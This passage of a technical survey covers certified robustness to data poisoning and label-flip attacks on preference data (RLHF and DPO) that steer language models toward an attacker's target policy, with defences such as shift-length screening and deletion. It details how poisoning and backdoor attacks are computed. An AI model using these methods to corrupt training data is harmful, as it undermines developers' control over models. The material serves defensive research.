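Xie's team also certifies predictions directly. They average the model's confidence in each class over many training runs and predict the class with the highest average. Let F₁ be the average confidence in that class and F₂ the average for the runner-up, both on clean data. If η is zero, k hostile users can lower F₁ by a factor of at most e^(kε) and raise F₂ by at most the same factor. The prediction therefore can't change as long as

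k < (1/(2ε)) · ln(F₁ / F₂)

A smaller ε increases the first factor, but it also requires more noise, which brings F₁ and F₂ closer together. Suppose that a learner at ε = 4 has confidences of 0.999 and 0.001. The limit is 0.86, so the certificate doesn't cover one hostile user. At ε = 0.63, with confidences of 0.97 and 0.03, the limit is 2.8 and the certificate covers two. At ε = 0.1, the noise might bring the confidences to 0.54 and 0.46, in which case the limit is 0.80 and the certificate again covers none.

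The cost floor measures only whether the attacker fails. A learner that ignores its data and always returns the same model has ε = 0 because no attacker can change its cost, but nobody would want to use it.

Xie and colleagues report that stricter privacy always raised the floor in their experiments. This follows from the formula if the clean cost J(D) is fixed, but extra noise can also change J(D). Suppose a learner has a clean cost of 3 at ε = 1 and 0.75 at the stricter ε = 0.1. Against one attacker, its floors are 1.10 and 0.68, so the stricter setting has the lower floor. Against two attackers, the floors are 0.41 and 0.61, so the stricter setting has the higher floor.

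On MNIST, the model at ε = 0.6298 had a clean accuracy of 97%, and the certificate covered up to about four hostile users. Elsewhere the paper gives a maximum of about five at ε ≈ 0.4, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that 0.6298 is the best setting. Results were weaker when the data differed more between users, because the shared model was less accurate.

The averages F₁ and F₂ are estimated from 1,000 training runs. To be 99% sure of each, Xie's team lowers F₁ and raises F₂ by a margin of 0.048. With that margin, the limit for even a perfectly confident MNIST model at ε = 0.6298 falls from 4.5 to 2.3, so the certificate covers at most two hostile users instead of four.

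Retraining also weakens the privacy guarantee. By simple addition, a thousand runs at ε = 0.6298 have a combined ε of about 630, which is too large to protect anyone's data if all the results are released. The robustness guarantee still holds, because it depends only on the ε of a single run. But it applies to the averaged prediction, and any one of the 1,000 models may give a different one.

Xie's team also tested privacy for single items, with ten users. On MNIST at ε ≈ 0.4, the certificate for single items covered about 12 poisoned items. At a similar ε, the certificate for whole users covered about 1,250 poisoned items, as long as no more than five users held them.

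### How far attacks stay above the floor

With all 317 items altered at ε = 0.1, the floor for a non-negative cost is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ times the clean cost, far below the 0.32 and 1.20 that Ma's attacks reached for label targeting and parameter targeting. Ma and colleagues also altered 100 items and found that the attack cost approached the floor as ε rose from 0.1 to 0.5. But with 100 items altered, the floor for a non-negative cost is already below 0.005% of the clean cost at ε = 0.1, so approaching the floor means little more than approaching zero.

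Xie and colleagues found that the floor was close to the measured costs when there were few hostile users, and well below them when there were many. Some of the agreement is automatic, since the floor equals the clean cost when there are no hostile users (k = 0). The gap narrowed when each hostile user poisoned a larger share of their local data, which suggests that the gap is partly due to weak attacks.

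The floor can also be too low, because it is derived from privacy alone and not from how the learner works. In the earlier example with 100 noisy parameters, the noise alone keeps the parameter-targeting cost at 0.5 or more. If the clean cost is 1, the privacy floor at kε = 1 is only 0.37, and it falls towards zero as the attacker changes more items. Ma and colleagues suggest that analysing the specific learner might give a higher floor.

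Privacy can also help an attacker in practice. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Your Privacy My Cloak* that privacy noise can hide the statistical signs that defences use to recognise malicious updates.

### Following every model that training could reach

*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) gives a different kind of certificate, which needs no privacy noise. The method keeps a lower and an upper limit for every parameter and updates both after each training step. The final limits form a box that contains every model the attacker could have produced within the budget, so the lowest cost in the box is a floor for all such attacks.

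For example, suppose a learner has one parameter, θ, and its loss on an item with label y is ½(θ − y)², so the gradient is θ − y. Training starts at θ = 0, and each step moves θ by half the average gradient over all ten items. The labels average 1, and the attacker may change two of them by up to 1 each, so the average can end up anywhere from 0.8 to 1.2.

After one step, θ is between 0.4 and 0.6. For the second step, the method combines every θ in that range with every possible average label. The gradient is then between −0.8 and −0.2, which puts the new θ between 0.5 and 1.0. If the attacker's target is θ* = 1.5, the parameter-targeting cost can't fall below ½(1.5 − 1.0)² = 0.125.

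The true range after two steps is 0.6 to 0.9, so the actual minimum is 0.18. The box is too wide because the method treats the old θ and the gradient as unrelated, although the gradient depends on θ. This error grows with every step. After ten steps, the calculated range is about 22.7 wide, while the true one is less than 0.4 wide. Useful guarantees therefore often require fewer passes through the data than usual, or larger batches, where each poisoned item makes up a smaller share and the box widens more slowly.

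Networks add another source of error. The method considers each parameter separately and assumes that the attacker poisoned the items that would move that parameter furthest, but those items are rarely the worst for all the other parameters. The limits also tend to get exponentially looser as networks get deeper.

*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) generalises the method. Besides boxes, it considers shapes that record how parameters depend on one another, which are tighter but take more computation. It also analyses several training steps together. In the one-parameter example, doing this for both steps gives the true range of 0.6 to 0.9.

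If the attacker can replace items with anything, a single item could have an unlimited gradient. The learner therefore has to clip every entry of each item's gradient to between −κ and κ, so that n replacements can add at most nκ to any entry of the sum. The certificate applies only to a learner that trains with this clipping. It also holds only for one random seed, whereas a privacy certificate covers an average over random runs.

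### Goals stated with safe predictions and sets of triggers

The 2024 method states targeted and backdoor goals without naming a single target label. Each input x has a set S(x) of safe predictions, and the attacker wants a prediction outside it. For a driving system, mistaking a lane marking for a person might count as safe, while the reverse would not. Written as costs for the attacker to minimise, the two goals are:

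Targeted: C(θ) = the share of inputs xᵢ for which the prediction on xᵢ is in S(xᵢ)

Backdoor: C(θ) = the share of inputs xᵢ for which the prediction is in S(xᵢ) for every x' in V(xᵢ)

A label-flipping attack has the targeted goal, with every label except y* counted as safe. For a backdoor goal, V(x) is the set of triggered versions of x the attacker may use, such as all images that differ from x by at most a fixed amount in each pixel. To certify an input against a backdoor, the method computes bounds on each class's score over the box of parameters and all of V(x). The input is certified if every class outside the safe set always scores below some other class.

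This attacker is very strong because it can use a different trigger for every input and choose each one after seeing the trained model. A model that is sensitive to small changes in its inputs will fail the test even if nobody poisoned it.

The privacy floor can also cover a set of triggers, because C can be any non-negative number computed from θ. For example, C can be the average loss for whichever trigger in the set works best against the trained model. The evaluator then has to use the same best-trigger cost for J(D), which will generally be lower than the cost for one fixed trigger.

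Sosnin and colleagues tested their 2024 method on a classifier that separates normal from abnormal retinal scans. The classifier has two convolutional layers, with 16 and 32 filters, and a dense layer of 100 units. They first trained it without the rarest abnormal class, using a procedure that makes models less sensitive to altered images. They then retrained only the dense layer on batches of 6,000 scans, half of them from the omitted class, and assumed that an attacker might have poisoned that half.

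| Attack | Certified result |
|---|---|
| Pixels altered by up to 0.02 | With more than about 500 altered scans per batch, the accuracy guarantee falls below the accuracy before retraining |
| Labels flipped | The same happens from about 600 flips per batch, or 20% of the new class |
| Backdoor, with the same limit on pixel changes in training and at test time | Certified accuracy on triggered scans falls below 50% at a limit of 0.009 |

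At budgets above those in the first two rows, an owner who cares only about guaranteed accuracy would do better not to retrain the model. Sosnin's team links the weak backdoor result to the model's sensitivity to altered scans, which exists even without poisoning.

They also retrained the dense layers of PilotNet, a larger network that predicts steering angles. It has convolutional layers of 24 to 64 filters and dense layers of 100, 50 and 10 units. In one test, the attacker could change 300 labels by up to 0.01 each. Retraining improved predictions on the new video, but the guaranteed error grew with the number of poisoned labels.

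All these budgets are per batch. If an evaluator knows only that a dataset contains up to 500 poisoned items, the certificate has to allow for all 500 being in one batch. The calculation typically takes less than twice as long as ordinary training.

On handwritten digits with flipped labels, a rival method gave guarantees at least as good as those from Sosnin's method in every setting. It splits the data into separate parts, trains a model on each and combines their predictions by vote. A flipped label can affect only one vote, so k flips can't overturn a lead of more than 2k votes. The rival method used 3,000 models in the comparison, while Sosnin's method certified one.

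### Exact certificates for very small models

In the most precise approach, from a February 2026 paper, Sosnin and colleagues write the attacker's changes, every training step and the final test as one mixed-integer program instead of using boxes. This is an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each training item has a variable that is 1 if the attacker changes the item and 0 if not. Other variables record whether each hidden unit is on for each item at each step. Constraints reproduce the gradients and parameter updates exactly.

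A solver searches for the best attack while tightening a limit that no attack can beat, as in the global search for attacks on logistic regression. The certificate is exact when the best attack found reaches that limit. If the solver runs out of time first, the limit is still a valid certificate.

For a targeted attack, the program maximises the number of test inputs that get the labels the attacker chose for them. For a backdoor attack, the test inputs become variables too, so the solver can search for triggers as well as poisoned data. An evaluator who wanted one trigger for all inputs could presumably require the same change to every input. The paper describes both goals, but its experiments cover only attacks that raise the number of test errors or stop training from converging.

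All the tested models have a single linear layer. The attacker had the largest budget in a regression on 320 diabetes patients with ten features each, and could change 50 labels by up to 0.5. The optimal attack made the training loss swing up and down instead of settling. On 80 iris flowers with four features each, the attacker could replace eight items with arbitrary ones.

The third task used 100 artificial points in two interlocking crescents, with nine features per point. Within an hour, the solver proved its attacks optimal only for budgets of up to five flipped labels. There are about 75 million ways to choose five labels out of 100, too many for a quick exhaustive search, but five labels are only 5% of the data. The earlier box methods gave a certified accuracy of 0% in the settings compared, which the researchers attribute to the small datasets.

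The program quickly becomes impractical for larger networks because it needs a separate on/off variable for each hidden unit, on each item in the batch, at each training step. A network with two layers of 100 units, trained for 1,000 steps on batches of 100, would need about 20 million variables.

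## A full case: flipped preference labels and a chosen policy

Developers often finish training a chat model with preference data. An annotator sees a prompt and two answers and records which is better, and that choice is the training label. A dishonest annotator can only swap the winner and the loser, not write prompts, answers or triggers. The attacks in this section use only these swaps to push the model toward a target policy, which sets how likely the model is to give each possible answer to each prompt. This goal is broader than a chosen label for chosen inputs.

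### From comparisons to a policy

Most methods assume that each answer a to a prompt x has a hidden reward r(x, a), and that a person prefers a to b with probability σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer fits a reward model to the comparisons, then trains the language model to earn a high reward without moving far from a starting model, the reference policy π_ref. The ideal result has a formula:

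π(a | x) is proportional to π_ref(a | x) · exp(r(x, a)/β)

A small β lets the policy move further from the reference. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) solves this formula for r and so needs no reward model. If an annotator preferred a to b, the loss on that comparison is

ℓ = −ln σ(β ln[π(a | x)/π_ref(a | x)] − β ln[π(b | x)/π_ref(b | x)])

### The fewest flips that reach a target

Kusaka and his co-authors fix the target policy and minimise the number of flips:

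choose p to minimise Σᵢ |pᵢ − pᵢ⁰|, so that training on p gives the target policy

Here pᵢ is the share of annotators who prefer the first answer in comparison i, and pᵢ⁰ is its value before the attack. With one annotator per comparison, every pᵢ is 0 or 1 and the sum is the number of flipped labels. The theory also allows pᵢ to take any value between 0 and 1.

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, r(x, a) = w · φ(x, a), and let dᵢ be the features of the first answer minus those of the second. The reward model's loss is lowest when

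Σᵢ (pᵢ − σ(w · dᵢ)) dᵢ = 0

The labels affect this condition only through the sum Σᵢ pᵢdᵢ, so two sets of labels with the same sum produce the same reward model. Given any attack pᴬ that reaches the target, the attacker can therefore look for a cheaper one with

Σᵢ pᵢdᵢ = Σᵢ pᵢᴬdᵢ and 0 ≤ pᵢ ≤ 1

Standard software can solve this linear program. It has one equation per feature and one unknown per comparison, so the attacker has many possible solutions when the dataset is large and the features are few. Adding features to the existing ones can only raise the minimum or leave it unchanged.

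Kusaka and colleagues also derive a lower bound. Let u be the change to the labels that has the same effect as pᴬ − p⁰ and the smallest sum of squares. Any other change c with that effect satisfies Σ cᵢuᵢ = Σ uᵢ², because c − u is orthogonal to u. Since Σ cᵢuᵢ is at most the largest |uᵢ| times Σ|cᵢ|,

number of flips ≥ Σ uᵢ² / (largest |uᵢ|)

If every pᵢ⁰ + uᵢ lies between 0 and 1, the attacker can use u itself, which gives an upper bound of Σ|uᵢ| flips. Otherwise, the researchers mix u with the original attack to bring the values back into range. In that case, their formula gives no saving if the original attack consists of complete flips.

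In an example with four comparisons and a single feature, the feature differences are 1, 1, 1 and 3, and the annotators preferred the first answer every time. Flipping the first three labels lowers Σ pᵢdᵢ by 3, and so does flipping only the fourth. Either attack makes the reward weight zero, so the model rates all answers equally. Here u = (−0.25, −0.25, −0.25, −0.75), which gives a lower bound of 0.75/0.75 = 1 flip and an upper bound of 1.5. The true minimum is 1 flip, equal to the lower bound.

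In tests on random features, the lower bound and Σ|uᵢ| differed by a factor of about three to four. The attacker saved flips once there were at least about five comparisons per feature. The attacker has to round the solution to real labels. With one annotator per comparison and a large dataset, rounding changed the reward model's preferences by about a tenth as much as the attack did.

### Fewer flips in language models

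Kusaka's team then tried the method on language models, using targets from *RLHFPoison* (2023), an attack that flips preference labels to make a model's answers longer. *RLHFPoison* flipped 5% of the labels, and the team used the linear program to look for an equivalent attack with fewer flips. They trained each model with DPO. The table shows how much longer the answers were than those of a model trained on clean labels.

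| Dataset and comparisons | Model | Features | Longer by, original attack | Longer by, reduced attack | Flips saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF, 73,907 | Phi-3.5-mini | 3,072 | 44% | 40% | 13.4% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, 73,907 | Llama-2-7b | 4,096 | 29% | 29% | 10.6% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, 73,907 | Llama-2-13b | 5,120 | 25% | 37% | 8.2% |
| HH-RLHF, 160,800 | Phi-3.5-mini | 3,072 | 55% | 27% | 30.4% |
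| HH-RLHF, 160,800 | Llama-2-7b | 4,096 | 108% | 87% | 29.8% |
| HH-RLHF, 160,800 | Llama-2-13b | 5,120 | 163% | 127% | 20.0% |

The savings grow as the number of comparisons increases and shrink as the number of features increases, which matches the theory. There were no savings on a third dataset, which had 3,820 comparisons.

It is less clear that the reduced attack achieves the same result. For Phi-3.5-mini on HH-RLHF, it used 70% of the flips and had about half the effect. An attacker might do as well by running the original attack with fewer flips, but the reported results don't include that comparison. Answer length is also only one feature of a policy, so models with equally long answers may differ in other ways.

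### Why a flip always has the same effect

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, study DPO directly, for policies of the form

π(a | x) is proportional to exp(θ · ψ(x, a))

where ψ(x, a) is a fixed list of features of length at most 1. Such a policy is called log-linear. The reference policy has the same form, with parameters θ_ref.

For one comparison, let d be the features of the preferred answer minus those of the other. Both answers belong to the same prompt, so the constants that make the probabilities add up to 1 cancel, and the loss becomes

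ℓ = −ln σ(β d · (θ − θ_ref))

This is logistic regression on feature differences. Let q = σ(β d · (θ − θ_ref)), the probability the model gives to the recorded preference. The gradient is −β(1 − q)d. If the attacker swaps the two answers, d changes sign and q becomes 1 − q, so the gradient becomes βqd. The flip therefore changes the gradient by

βqd + β(1 − q)d = βd

The q terms cancel, so flipping the label shifts the gradient by βd for any q. At q = 0.9, the gradient goes from −0.1βd to 0.9βd, and at q = 0.6 it goes from −0.4βd to 0.6βd. The shift doesn't depend on the parameters, so the attacker can compute it before training starts.

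Let vᵢ = βdᵢ be the shift for comparison i, and let g be the gradient of the total clean loss at the target parameters θ*, including a penalty on the distance from θ_ref. The penalty makes the loss strongly convex, so training ends at θ* exactly when

(sum of vᵢ over the flipped comparisons) = −g

This is the gradient-cancelling condition from parameter targeting, except that an attacker who can only flip labels has to use the vectors already in the data. It also corresponds to Kusaka's constraint with every pᵢ equal to 0 or 1.

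### Choosing vectors with a given sum

Suppose three comparisons have the shifts (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the required sum is (1, 1). The attacker can reach it by flipping either the first two or only the third. The eight possible sets of flips have seven different sums. If the required sum were (1.5, 0.5), no set would reach it, and the closest ones would miss by about 0.71. If each comparison had two annotators, the attacker could reach (1.5, 0.5) by flipping both labels on the first comparison and one on the third. No flips or partial flips can reach (−1, 0), because none of the shifts has a negative entry.

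An exact match isn't necessary. If the flips leave a gradient of length ε at θ*, and the loss curves upwards by at least m in every direction, the trained parameters are within ε/m of θ*. The parameter-targeting cost is then at most ½(ε/m)².

Because no feature list is longer than 1, no shift is longer than 2β, and the attacker needs at least

k ≥ (‖g‖ − ε)/(2β)

flips. With β = 0.1, ‖g‖ = 20 and ε = 0, that is 100 flips. A smaller β makes each flip weaker, but the part of g that comes from the comparisons also contains a factor β, so lowering β doesn't necessarily make the learner safer.

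A tighter test uses the directions of the shifts. Let B be the length of the longest shift and μ the largest absolute cosine between any two. No attack with K flips can succeed if

(‖g‖ − ε)² > B²(K + μK(K − 1))

If every shift has length 1, ten flips in the same direction add up to a length of 10. At μ = 0.263, ten flips can add up to at most about 5.8. They can't reach a target beyond that limit, and they may not reach every target within it.

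Finding the best set of flips is NP-hard in general, so the researchers propose two approximate attacks. One minimises

(length of the remaining gradient)² + M² × (number of flips)

using methods for finding nearby points in a lattice. M has to be small enough that leaving out a necessary flip never pays. In the example with three shifts, no flips leave a squared length of 2, so M must be below about 1.41. At M = 2, the formula would prefer to flip nothing.

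The other attack is greedy. At each step, it flips the comparison whose shift is best aligned with the sum still required. Its success is guaranteed only when the shifts point in sufficiently different directions. If all shifts have the same length and an exact attack with K flips exists, the greedy attack finds it when μ < 1/(2K − 1), which means μ must be below 0.077 for seven flips. The alignment score ignores sign, so in the example a shift of (−1, −1) would tie with (1, 1), although choosing it would double the required sum.

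Yang and colleagues tested both attacks on comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset. They chose seven of 50 comparisons at random and used the sum of the shifts from flipping their labels as the target. Both attacks found the same seven flips, the lattice attack in 0.69 seconds and the greedy attack in 0.00014 seconds. The sum of absolute differences in probability between the resulting policy and the policy trained on clean labels was about 0.224.

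On 401 comparisons with ten hidden flips, the greedy attack did better on a subset with μ = 0.263 than on a random one with μ = 0.807. Its guarantee covered at most two flips in the first subset and one in the second, so the attack can work with far more flips than the guarantee covers.

The researchers built every target from a known set of flips, so an exact attack always existed. The experiments therefore test whether the methods can find a hidden attack, not whether flips can produce a policy that someone actually wants. When M was too large and the lattice attack missed many of the known flips, the distance to the intended policy hardly changed.

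### How close flips get to a chosen policy

In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) tested a target built by training a log-linear policy on clean labels and reversing the sign of every parameter, rather than by flipping a few labels. When θ_ref is zero, flipping every label has the same effect on the loss as reversing the sign of every parameter, so flipping the whole dataset reaches this target exactly.

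The greedy attack could flip at most 30% of 6,000 comparisons. The table shows the gradient remaining at the target, as a fraction of the original gradient, averaged over three runs.

| Dataset | 5% flipped | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Human Preferences | 0.674 | 0.493 | 0.244 | 0.102 |
| HH-RLHF | 0.698 | 0.520 | 0.271 | 0.174 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.675 | 0.478 | 0.273 | 0.151 |

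With 5% of the labels flipped, the attack cancelled only about a third of the gradient, though a better search might cancel more. Even at 30%, a small remaining gradient doesn't guarantee that the policy is close to the target, because the bound on the distance between them is divided by m, which can be very small.

Carefully chosen flips moved the policy much further than random ones. In a run with 160,000 comparisons, the researchers flipped 30% of the labels using each of three methods and measured the KL divergence between the clean and attacked policies, which is zero when two policies are identical. Random flips moved the policy by 0.041, flipping the comparisons with the longest shifts moved it by 0.155, and the greedy attack moved it by 0.289. Flips without a target can still do damage. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) reports that DPO's accuracy at predicting preferences fell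 sharply as the share of flipped labels rose.

An attacker who can add comparisons has more freedom. In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) assume the attacker can write a pair of answers with any feature difference, which makes any log-linear target policy reachable. They ask how many pairs the attacker must add. Their analysis uses the same constant, about 0.2785, that sets the threshold for reaching target parameters in logistic regression.

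### Beyond log-linear policies

In a neural network, flipping a label still changes the gradient by an exact amount:

β(∇ ln π(a | x) − ∇ ln π(b | x))

But this vector now depends on the parameters. The attacker can compute the shifts at θ* and choose flips that cancel the gradient there. Training may still converge to different parameters, because the loss can have many points where the gradient is zero.

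The October paper tests the method on a network with eight hidden units and fixed input features. The attacker's target came from training on the same comparisons with every label reversed. Flipping 30% of the labels reduced the gradient at the target to 9.7% of its original size and moved the policy by a KL divergence of 0.213. This suggests that the method can work without a log-linear policy, though the network was far smaller than a language model.

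In RLHF, flips also cause fixed shifts in the training of a linear reward model, but the developer then trains the policy in a separate stage. *RLHFPoison* reports that a reward model that ranked answers' safety more accurately didn't always lead to a safer language model. An attack could therefore hit its target reward exactly and still miss its target policy.

When the network can change its features during training, Kusaka's team can prove only a weaker lower bound. In the worst case, the network reduces all its features to a single number, the attacker's target reward. The attacker then has to satisfy one equation instead of thousands, which may take far fewer flips. This worst case is probably too pessimistic for real training. Kusaka's team also counts an attack as successful if the target reward is one of several equally good solutions, even if training finds another.

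When features change, label flips can also have effects that are impossible in a log-linear model. In such a model, if a trigger has its own feature and no comparison contains the trigger, every shift is zero in that feature, so no flip can affect its weight. FLIP, the label-only attack on image networks, nevertheless planted backdoors whose triggers were absent from the training data.

Both attacks also assume that the attacker knows every comparison and its label, and the log-linear attack needs the exact features too. A real annotator may see only a small batch and not know what other annotators answered or which model the developer will train.

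### What a data owner can compute

Given the features, the owner of a preference dataset can compute the length of every shift before training. This works even if the labels are untrustworthy, because flipping a label reverses the shift without changing its length. In the dataset of 160,000 comparisons, 35,256 had a shift of zero, so flipping their labels would have no effect on that log-linear model.

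For a particular harmful policy, the owner can compare ‖g‖ with the total length of the K longest shifts. If ‖g‖ is greater, no K flips can produce that policy exactly. To assess one untrusted annotator, the owner can include only the comparisons that person labelled, which gives a stricter limit than using the whole dataset.

Calculating g, unlike calculating the shift lengths, requires clean labels. After a successful attack, the gradient at the attacker's target is close to zero, so an owner who used the poisoned labels would conclude that reaching the target takes almost no flips. As with target parameters, another policy may be equally harmful and much easier to reach.

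The minimum number of flips needed to produce a given policy grows with the dataset. If the owner collects ten times as many comparisons of the same kind, the part of g that comes from the data becomes about ten times as long, and the lower bound on flips for the same target also grows about tenfold. So for these targets the share of dishonest labels is more informative than their number, whereas Souly's team found the opposite for backdoors.

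A defender can also use the shift lengths to delete the K comparisons whose flips could do the most damage. Yang and colleagues prove a limit on how far K flips can then move the average gradient from its value on the full, clean data. The limit includes the damage from deleting honest comparisons, and it fails if the attacker made more than K flips.

In the run with 160,000 comparisons, deletion reduced the change in policy from 0.155 to 0.018 when the attacker had flipped the longest shifts. Against the greedy attack, deletion raised the change from 0.289 to 0.335, while a penalty on moving away from the reference policy lowered it to 0.130. Using both lowered it to 0.118. However, the penalty alone moved the policy by 0.069 even when there was no attack.
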